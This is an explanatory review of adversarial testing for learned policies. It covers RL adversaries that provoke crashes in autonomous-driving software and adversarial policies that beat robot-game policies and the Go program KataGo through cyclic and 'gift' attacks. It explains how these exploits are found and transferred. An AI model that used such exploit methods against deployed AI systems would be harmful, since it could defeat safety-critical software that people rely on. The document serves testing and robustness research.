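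The high crash rate is largely due to the drivers. All three were trained with reinforcement learning, and each observed only the distance to the next point on its route, its own speed and turning rate, and whether there was a vehicle in front. A driver with only these inputs can't detect a car approaching from the side. The crashes are avoidable in principle, but a developer would already know that such a driver needs better observations. Ruan and colleagues also selected the scenarios that worked best against a stand-in driver, so the 89.3 per cent doesn't measure how often the adversary succeeds on an ordinary attempt.

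The rates were much lower against more capable drivers. In 100 left-turn scenarios, ScenePilot caused the simulator's built-in autopilot to crash in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent for an earlier method, KING. Against a driver that received the positions of nearby objects directly from the simulator, the rates were 15 per cent for ScenePilot and 0 for KING. Against one that worked from raw sensor data, they were 16 and 4 per cent. These lower rates are more informative than the 89.3 per cent, because the failures of drivers that usually cope are worth studying.

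*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines plausibility and avoidability. Its adversary learns from recorded traffic rather than by trial and error. A network predicts which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate (63 × 63) a human driver would be likely to choose next. Twice a second, the program selects from the 20 most likely combinations the one that brings the adversary closest to the driver under test while leaving that driver able to avoid a collision.

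To judge whether there is a way out, a second network estimates

V(s) = min over all driving policies of (max over future steps of h)

The value h is 16 when the two cars are dangerously close and −1 otherwise. The inner maximum is the value of h at the worst moment of a run, and the outer minimum is that value under the best possible driver. If V is zero or less, some driver starting from state s could keep the cars from getting dangerously close. Cui and colleagues had no perfect driver to measure V with, so they trained the network on 300,000 recorded interactions between simulated road users. Its estimate of what the best driver could do is an extrapolation from the behavior of imperfect drivers.

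They then tested 1,000 traffic scenes from Waymo's public data. The tested car first repeated its recorded path and couldn't react, and the adversary hit it in 76.1 per cent of scenes. A planner that could react then took over and solved 86.5 per cent of them. Without the feasibility limit, the adversary hit the car in 82.7 per cent of scenes, but the planner solved only 52.7 per cent. With ADV-BMT, a rival method, the collision rate was 91.5 per cent and the planner solved 32.4 per cent.

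Cui and colleagues interpret the unsolved scenes as mostly unavoidable crashes that the limit removes. The planner can show that a scene is solvable by solving it, but it may also fail a solvable scene by making a mistake, which is the kind of failure a tester wants to find. Some of the failures that the limit removed could have been such mistakes. Running a better driver in the same scenes would help separate them from unavoidable crashes.

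### What restraint costs

Every restriction can also hide a fault. In the earlier one-step example, cutting in has an expected reward of 0.1. Suppose the testers subtract 0.2 for cutting in, because careful drivers don't do it. Cutting in is now worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and dropping back is worth 0. The adversary learns to drop back, and the testers never discover that the driver brakes too late in one cut-in out of ten.

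More generally, if a manoeuvre carries a penalty *c* and a crash earns a reward *R*, the adversary attempts the manoeuvre only if the chance of a crash is greater than *c* / *R*. With a penalty of 0.2 and a reward of 1, every fault that appears in fewer than one attempt in five stays hidden. Raising the reward to 10 lowers the threshold to one in fifty. STARS is the extreme case, since its penalty for changing lanes exceeds its reward for a crash. Later versions of a driver have rarer faults, so a penalty that suited an early version may hide most of the faults in a later one.

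Koren and colleagues' reward largely avoids this problem. It penalises a run without a crash by at least 10,000, so a one-in-ten chance of a crash raises the expected reward by at least 1,000, far more than any penalty for unusual behaviour in their experiments. The likelihood term therefore mainly affects which crash the adversary chooses. The disadvantage is that an adversary with no plausible way to cause a crash will choose an absurd one, as it did with the pedestrians who moved towards the car.

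Unlike a penalty, a firm limit doesn't reduce the adversary's reward for actions within it, so even a rare fault is worth pursuing. Actions outside the limit are forbidden, however often they would cause a crash. The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. Cui and colleagues varied the number of likely actions from which their adversary could choose. The last column measures how far the adversary's speeds differ from those of the recorded drivers, with 0 meaning no difference.

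| Actions to choose from | Hits on a car that can't react | Scenes the planner solved | Difference from human speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Going from 20 actions to 10 brings the adversary's speeds only slightly closer to human speeds but removes almost three quarters of its hits. Going from 20 to 50 adds few hits but triples the difference from human speeds. Testers who tried only the strictest setting would have concluded that dangerous encounters were rare in these scenes. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold ε during training, so their adversary learns both close to the physical limit and well inside it.

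## What have adversaries found in game-playing policies?

In a game with a winner and a loser, testers can reward the adversary for winning, so they don't have to decide which failures to reward. The game's rules limit what the adversary can do. Two well-known sets of experiments, one with simulated robots and one with the board game Go, show what adversaries find under these conditions.

### Winning without standing up

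Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2018 for games between two simulated robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing this. In *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In two sumo games, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants", each player tries to stay up until the other falls. Each player observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

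The policies had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps through *self-play*, in which a policy trains against current or older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze these policies and trained adversaries against them with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

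In *You Shall Not Pass*, the best of five adversaries won 86 per cent of games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for the normal opponent. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary in *Kick and Defend* never stood up either.

In the sumo game, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid policies it faced fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, which was worse than the normal opponents did.

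The attack worked poorly against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what the policy observes, and an ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers, while a humanoid's take up 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observation.

### Hiding the adversary from the runner

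The adversary might have won simply because its body was in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position. The opponents played as before. The table gives the percentage of games each opponent won.

| Opponent | Runner observes the opponent | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
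| Adversary | 86 | 1 |

Masking made the runner worse against the normal opponent, as expected, but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was on the ground with or without masking, so physical obstruction can't explain its success. The runner fell because of how it responded to what it observed. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

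The runner didn't fall simply because its opponent was unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tried an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force, and both won less than 1 per cent of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and sumo. In *Kick and Defend* they won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so some of the adversary's wins in that game may have required little skill.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, the numbers passed between layers. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how likely the activations were against other opponents. The activations were least likely against the adversary and only slightly more likely against the random opponent.

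The unusual activations are weaker evidence about the cause than the masking test. The random opponent produced activations that were almost as unusual, yet it hardly ever won in most of the games. A falling runner also observes its own limbs in unusual positions, so the fall may cause some of the unusual activations. The experiments show that particular movements by the adversary make the runner fall, but not which features of those movements matter.

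### Attacking a superhuman policy

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robot policies played below human level, so they may have been vulnerable just because they weren't very good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger policy, the Go program KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a Go program, uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each next move and the chance of winning. It then searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman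 above 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating was more than 600 points above the best human player's.

The adversary trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only its own moves as training data. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries had less access, since they could only observe their opponents' actions.

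The adversary also searches before it moves. From a position *x*, at its own turns, the search explores the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after that move, and π(c) is the probability the adversary's network gives it. S(x) and S(c) count the positions explored so far from *x* and after *c*, leaving out most of those where KataGo is to move. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves that the search has explored less. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

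An ordinary search favours the opponent's replies that are worst for the searching player. The adversary's search instead draws each reply from KataGo's network. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo plays one particular reply, which its network gives a probability of 0.05. An ordinary search that finds this reply values the trap at 0, while the adversary's search values it at 0.95. The adversary's search thus treats KataGo as part of the environment, like the fixed driver in the earlier cut-in example.

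This model of KataGo is imperfect because the real KataGo also searches, which makes it more likely to find the right reply. Wang and colleagues tried running KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary started with a random network, which would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo. It therefore trained first against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version, it trained against that version with more search, increasing in stages to 131,072 visits.

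### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the computer rules used in the test, those stones stopped KataGo from scoring the territory. Human players would normally agree that the stones were lost and remove them before counting. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

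Wang and colleagues say that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had configured it to use them. Its early pass was therefore a real fault and not just a technicality, though it doesn't matter much to people who play by human rules. When they stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against this modified version, found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

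This *cyclic attack* also works against the original KataGo, with no restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but it still loses most games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

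Training the adversary took a lot of computing power, about 14 per cent of the amount used to train KataGo, but less than 2 per cent as many games. The share of computing power was higher because KataGo searched heavily in the adversary's later training games. Testers who attack a slow driving policy would likewise need a lot of computing power to run it during training.

### Other programs and human players

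Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but still surprising, because the adversary loses to human amateurs. Its search also kept predicting KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves these opponents played.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other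 leading programs.

The human results show that the weakness is general. A person who understands the exploit can adapt it to other opponents, whereas the trained adversary's version is fitted to one. Similarly, a developer who checks only whether an adversary's crashes recur with another driving policy could underestimate how widespread a fault is.

Tseng and colleagues later attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, whose developers had added cyclic positions to its training. One adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits with a "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives. Pelrine learned this attack too,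 and the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which the attack beats KataGo.

### Why the ring goes unnoticed

KataGo's developer suggested that the program's convolutional network caused the weakness. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 per cent of games to a cyclic adversary adapted to it, even with 65,536 visits per move. They think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a policy that only plays against itself may never explore such positions.

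Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that the type of network still matters. They combined convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the attack's probability of success from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They tested this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. They did not train an adversary against the new network, and such an adversary might have done better.

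Both of Ju and colleagues' networks had learned from a million human games, so self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Large rings are probably too rare in both human and self-play games for a network to learn much about them.

KataGo itself began switching to transformers in the summer of 2026. According to KataGo's website, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to assume that the change alone has removed the weakness.

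### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

Suppose a policy faces 1,000 kinds of opponent, always beats 999 of them and always loses to the other one. If each kind is equally common, it wins 99.9 per cent of its games, but its worst-case win rate is zero. Further training against the usual opponents can make the policy stronger without exposing this fault.

*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a two-stone handicap gave Shin a lead of about 17 points at the start of the second game, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won that game by 4.5 points. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Ordinary playing strength clearly can't explain both results, but the versions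 and playing conditions differed, so the results don't measure the exact size of the weakness.

The results are also *non-transitive*: as in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking predicts who beats whom. In Go, KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle is evidence that the adversary has found a specific weakness in KataGo and hasn't just become a better Go player.

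Rating systems such as Elo can't represent a cycle of this kind. They give each player one number and predict the weaker player's chance of winning from the difference D:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

If the adversary's results against amateurs gave it an Elo rating 2,000 points below KataGo's, it should beat KataGo in about one game in 100,000. KataGo's developers use a variety of networks in rating games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these are all KataGo networks and are likely to share weaknesses.

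Kuutti and colleagues' car-following tests had a similar reversal, since the follower that looked safer in conventional testing did far worse against an adversary.

### Where driving differs from a game

These games are zero-sum, so a policy is at fault if an adversary pushes its average result below *v*, the average that an optimal policy can guarantee. In Go, an optimal player wins at least half its games if it plays each colour equally often, but KataGo, at 4,096 visits, won less than 3 per cent of its games against an adversary.

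A single loss may not prove a fault. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a chess variant in which players can't see the whole board. It aims for equilibrium play, which involves some randomness, and it occasionally loses in two moves, even to a beginner who plays the right ones. Testers need a win rate over many games to show that a policy falls below *v*.

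In *You Shall Not Pass*, nobody knows *v*, since the runner and blocker have different tasks. Gleave and colleagues argue that the adversary's success shows that the runner and its normal opponent were not in equilibrium. That alone doesn't show which of the two was weak, but the masked runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversary, so the original runner was losing to an easily beaten opponent.

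A driving test can be treated as a zero-sum game that the adversary wins if the driver crashes. An adversary that is free to ram can hit even an optimal driver, so *v* is close to the worst possible result and hardly any policy can fall below it. By this standard, a reckless driver is no more exploitable than a careful one. Limiting the adversary to avoidable situations, as ScenePilot and SaFeR try to do, raises *v*. If an optimal driver could always prevent a crash under those limits, every crash would again reveal a fault in the driving policy.

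Real driving is also partly cooperative, since almost everyone on the road wants to arrive safely. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why ordinary adversaries fail in cooperative games. Their small example works equally well with two cars that meet on a narrow road and share a score:

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right | Other car rams |
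|---|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Driver keeps right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the driver's score always rams. The driver gets −1 whatever it does, so the crash gives its developers nothing to fix. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible policy of the other player. Ramming is never a best response here, because the adversary shares the score. Keeping right is allowed, because it is the best response to a driver who keeps right. If the driver under test always keeps left, the adversary keeps right and the score is 0. This reveals a weakness that the driver can reduce by choosing a side at random, which guarantees 0.5 on average.

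In a zero-sum game, an adversary that lowers its opponent's score as far as possible also raises its own as far as possible. It is already playing a best response, so requiring one has no effect.

Cooperation also makes it more important to compare a trained adversary with a random one. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one member of a cooperating team act at random can severely increase the team's failure rate. A random opponent almost never won *You Shall Not Pass*, but a car that brakes and steers at random could cause many crashes. A driving adversary's crashes are evidence of a learned exploit only if it causes more of them than a random car would.

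Requiring the adversary to play a best response would be too strict for many driving tests. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the line isn't playing a best response to anyone, but a driving policy still has to avoid that car if it can.

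## How does an adversary overfit?

In machine learning, a model *overfits* when it matches its training data closely but does badly on anything else. An adversary's training data are its own attempts to crash one driver in one simulator, so it can overfit in three ways:

- *To a failure mode.* The adversary finds one way to make the driver crash and keeps repeating it, so the driver's other faults stay hidden.
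- *To a version of the driver.* Its manoeuvres work against the driver it trained against, but not against a slightly different driver with the same fault.
- *To the training conditions.* Its manoeuvres depend on particular starting positions, a particular map or a quirk of the simulator.

### Why one way to crash is enough

Suppose hard braking always makes the driver crash, and so does cutting in. An adversary that always brakes gets the same reward as one that alternates between the two, but training still tends to produce the one that always brakes.

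Say the adversary starts by braking in 20 per cent of its attempts, cutting in in 10 per cent and driving normally in the other 70. A crash earns 1, so the average reward is 0.3. A very simple actor keeps one adjustable score per manoeuvre and makes each manoeuvre's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. On average, training then changes the score of manoeuvre *a* in proportion to

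π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

where π(a) is the manoeuvre's probability and r(a) its reward. This gives +0.14 for braking, +0.07 for cutting in and −0.21 for normal driving. Braking gains twice as much as cutting in only because the adversary tries it twice as often. If training continues in small steps until 99 per cent of attempts end in a crash, the adversary brakes in 92.5 per cent of them and cuts in in 6.5 per cent. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to 14:1. By then almost every attempt earns the average reward, so there is little left to learn.

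*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a similar model for language models that can solve a problem in several ways. In the idealised version, the correct solution that is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites examples from several fields where policies settled on a few solutions even though many were almost equally good.

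An entropy bonus works against this. If the actor receives a bonus with weight τ for varying its choices, its best policy is

π(a) ∝ exp(V(a) / τ)

where V(a) is the expected reward of manoeuvre *a*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives a more general version of this formula. Suppose braking causes a crash 90 per cent of the time and cutting in 60 per cent. With τ = 0.1, the adversary brakes 20 times as often as it cuts in. With τ = 1, it brakes only 1.35 times as often, but it also spends about a fifth of its attempts driving harmlessly. Testers therefore pay for variety with fewer crashes.

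The shape of the actor's output distribution can also contribute to overfitting. A single bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent "brake hard or accelerate hard, but nothing in between". Once the curve has narrowed around hard braking, the adversary almost never tries accelerating, so it doesn't learn whether that would also work.

### Different manoeuvres, same fault

In the car-following experiments by Kuutti and colleagues, each training run settled on one kind of behaviour, but the behaviour could differ greatly between runs, even with the same follower and speed limits. Kuutti and colleagues therefore recommend combining the results of several runs.

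The two examples look different, but both exploit the follower's habit of accelerating to close a gap. If failures with the same cause count as one failure mode, the two runs revealed only one. Counting each manoeuvre separately would overstate how much the testers had learned.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports the same problem in adaptive stress testing, the search for a system's most likely failures. Two cars approached a crosswalk in a single lane while two pedestrians tried to cross. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the cars' sensors, and it returned the 25 failures with the highest rewards. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped well short of the crossing, so the car could not have prevented the failure.

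The researchers then tried *reward augmentation*, which means adding terms to the reward to steer the search. In this experiment, a failure earned more the further it was from the failures already found. To measure the distance between two failures, the program divides both paths into the same number of segments, takes the average position in each segment, and averages the distances between matching positions. With the same amount of search, the 25 failures were more varied:

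| Type of failure | Original reward | With reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the failures now pointed to possible faults in the cars' driving. The other 15 showed the weakness of measuring variety by position, because a pedestrian can walk up to a stopped car along many paths and earn the bonus every time.

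A separate experiment, with one car and one pedestrian, changed the reward to account for fault. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the run. The car was blameless in most collisions under the original reward, but under the new one it had behaved improperly in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the run. The researchers left combining the two rewards to future work.

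### A commercial truck

Most of these experiments use simple research drivers, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in a simulated highway cut-in (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*).

At each step, their program added an error to the truck's perceived position of the nearest vehicle. They didn't train another road user, and an adversary in the sense used here can't alter the truck's inputs, but the learning problem is much the same. Larger errors were less likely, and the typical size of an error grew with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation was 2 metres along the road. These figures describe the worst sensor that a safety specification would allow, not a measured one.

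Warner and colleagues compared two ways of concentrating on the rare errors that cause crashes, both of which they class as importance sampling. For adaptive stress testing, they trained a soft actor-critic agent with the usual reward for likely failures. For the alternative, they used a *diffusion model*, a generative network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a realistic example. They repeatedly retrained this model on the 30 per cent of error sequences that had brought the vehicles closest together. Each method had 1,000 training runs. The table shows the results after training, along with those of a baseline that drew errors at random.

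| Method | Runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The random errors had made a standard research driver crash in 40 per cent of runs, so the truck's software was much harder to defeat. Stress testing found crashes efficiently, but the errors it needed were much less likely than the diffusion model's, and its crashes resembled each other. Warner and colleagues describe this as mode collapse and call the diffusion model's failures more diverse. But the diffusion model produced only nine collisions, and in four of them the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

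To see what the stress-testing crashes had in common, Warner and colleagues analyzed 300 of them with principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern every time, while the errors along the road varied more. The researchers used a clustering program to sort the crashes into three groups and reconstructed a typical error sequence for each. These sequences caused crashes again in every scenario they tried.

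They interpret the groups as three failure modes. Three is probably too many, because K-means, the clustering method, divides data into as many groups as the user requests. The first three patterns also accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation. The groups may be three versions of one fault, in which the truck misjudges where the other vehicle is during the cut-in.

The reconstructed sequences also contained a needless step. To cause a crash, the agent had to shift the perceived vehicle to the left, but it first shifted it to the right. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the agent's attempt to maximise likelihood and reward. That explanation is puzzling, since the likelihood term is highest when there is no error, so a needless shift lowers the reward. More likely, the shift happened to come before crashes early in training, and 1,000 runs weren't enough for the agent to unlearn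 it. A developer who assumed the shift helped cause the crash might look for a fault in how the truck responds to rightward errors. Rerunning the simulation without the shift would show whether it matters.

### When the driver changes

An adversary is supposed to adapt to the driver under test. This becomes overfitting when testers use the adversary against another driver and treat the adversary's failures as evidence that the new driver is safe.

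Suppose a driving policy brakes for a car that cuts in less than 20 metres ahead but ignores one that cuts in further away. An adversary learns to cut in at 21 metres and then brake hard. The next software version raises the threshold to 25 metres. The adversary still cuts in at 21 metres, but the policy now responds in time, so the crashes stop. The fault is still there, and cutting in at 26 metres would expose it.

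*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a general weakness of adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. They are tied to one driver, so they need resource-intensive retraining for each new system.

Two drivers can also fail equally often in different ways. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three drivers with E², which generates traffic using a diffusion model of ordinary driving and steers a few vehicles towards a collision. The attackers are not trained with reinforcement learning. The first driver in the table follows hand-written rules on a map of lanes. The second is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead, and the third, BITS, is partly learned. One run can include several kinds of impact, so the middle columns can add up to more than the total.

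| Driver | Runs with a crash | Front | Side | Rear | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane rules | 51.4% | 11.4% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 2.1 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 51.4% | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 2.2 m/s |
| BITS | 25.7% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 19.7 m/s |

Guo and colleagues attribute the rule-based driver's many side impacts to its rigid lane-keeping. A tester who saw only that driver's crashes would probably pay too little attention to frontal impacts when testing the second driver. BITS would also look safest by crash rate alone, although its rarer crashes happened at about nine times the speed. The experiment doesn't test transfer directly, because E² started from scratch with each driver.

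Other evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the attacks found against one learned driver were mostly cut-ins, while those against another also included head-on threats and sudden braking. But *Challenger* (2025) selected scenes in which one learned driver crashed and found that a substantial share also made other drivers crash, which may be because some scenes are hard for any driver.

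*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a trained adversary. Its method, CARS, also uses a diffusion model, but trains it further with PPO. At every step, a separate program picks the vehicle that most threatens the driver, and the adversary's policy controls that vehicle. The reward has terms for closing in and colliding, but none for fault.

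CARS assigns fault after a crash by replaying the adversary's path exactly and replacing the tested driver with a reference driver. The reference driver is based on UN Regulation No. 157, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². If it avoids the collision, CARS holds the tested driver responsible. This shows that the crash was avoidable, but not who broke a rule. Because the reference driver can't steer off the recorded path, the method misses crashes that only a swerve would have prevented. As in any replay, the adversary also can't respond to the reference driver.

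Xiao and colleagues then kept the adversary fixed and changed either the tested driver or the traffic data. The total number of crashes in the table is calculated from their counts and percentages.

| Test | All crashes | Avoidable crashes | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original driver, Boston and Singapore | 408 | 362 | 88.7% |
| Simpler diffusion-based driver | 180 | 158 | 87.8% |
| Driver with a different design (CTG) | 315 | 271 | 86.0% |
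| Chinese highways | 470 | 359 | 76.4% |
| German roundabout | 927 | 533 | 57.5% |

The adversary caused fewer than half as many crashes against the simpler driver, which suggests that it depends on the driver it trained against. Xiao and colleagues conclude the opposite from the shares, but the avoidable share describes only the crashes that happened, so it could stay at 88 per cent while the number of crashes fell. They don't report the number of runs for each driver, so the crash rates are unknown. The simpler driver might also be safer. Training a new adversary against it would settle the question. If the new adversary caused many more crashes, the old one had overfitted.

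### When the road changes

Training adjusts an adversary's network only for situations that occur in training, so its actions in other situations are unreliable. If every episode starts with the adversary 40 metres ahead, it may learn to brake after six seconds instead of when the driver is accelerating. Both rules work when the adversary starts 40 metres ahead, but only the second works when it starts 60 metres ahead.

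An adversary can also overfit to a simulator's quirks. In Behzadan and Munir's racing simulator, the adversary apparently kept earning the collision reward as long as it pushed the other car. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, an adversary may rely on a swerve that no real car could make.

Warner and colleagues tested their trained agent with the cut-in distance 5 metres longer and 5 metres shorter. All 200 runs ended in a crash, so the agent hadn't just memorised one distance. But 5 metres is a small change on a highway, and they call for more varied training scenarios to prevent overfitting. They haven't tested whether the failures carry over to a real truck.

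The results of CARS on new roads are harder to interpret. The adversary caused many crashes at the German roundabout, but a much smaller share were avoidable. The adversary may have learned to approach in ways that leave a driver room to brake on ordinary streets but not on a curve. The reference driver is also a poor test of avoidability there, since it was designed for conflicts along a lane.

### Ways to find more failures

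The simplest remedy is to train many adversaries from different random starting networks. This works only if the runs find different faults. Suppose 80 per cent of runs find fault A, 15 per cent find fault B and 5 per cent find fault C. Five runs, the number that Kuutti and colleagues used for each setting, would have a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of missing fault C. Testers would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

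Varying the starting states can lead a single adversary to learn several manoeuvres and choose between them according to the situation, because a manoeuvre that works from one position may be impossible from another. It also reduces overfitting to the training conditions, and testers can measure how much remains by holding out some positions and maps. But from any one position, the adversary still has no reason to learn a second way to make the driving policy crash.

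Testers can train a separate adversary for each type of accident. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to describe an accident type, such as a collision during a left lane change, and write six candidate reward functions for it. The program trains adversaries with each function, and a person picks the best using statistics and videos. Another network then learns to distinguish the intended accident from other types and from crashes that weren't the driver's fault, and its score becomes part of the reward.

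Qiu and colleagues compared AED with VDARS, which uses a single hand-written reward. Across three training runs with different random seeds, VDARS typically found only one or two of three accident types, which suggests that restarts alone add little variety. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the driver under test caused each type of accident, with VDARS first and AED second.

| Road, driver and number of attackers | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end |
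|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, value iteration, 2 | 34.2 / 100 | 39.6 / 95.0 | 2.3 / 60.6 |
| Highway, DQN variant, 3 | 58.2 / 88.9 | 0 / 12.2 | 0 / 55.0 |
| Roundabout, DQN variant, 2 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 1.5 / 3.9 | 5.3 / 21.7 |

Testers who used VDARS against the DQN variant with three attackers would have concluded that the driver's only problem was with left lane changes. AED's advantage comes partly from how the comparison was set up, because each of its adversaries trained for one of the accident types being counted. AED's main limitation is that a person or a language model must think of the accident type first, so it trains no adversary for a fault that fits none of the three descriptions.

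A broader reward can reveal failures that nobody listed in advance. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains its adversary to lower the driver's own return rather than to cause crashes. The adversary also made the driver stall at intersections and stray from its route.

Curiosity bonuses reward the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict its output in the situations the adversary encounters. The predictions are poor in new situations and improve with repetition, so the method adds the prediction error to the reward as a measure of novelty.

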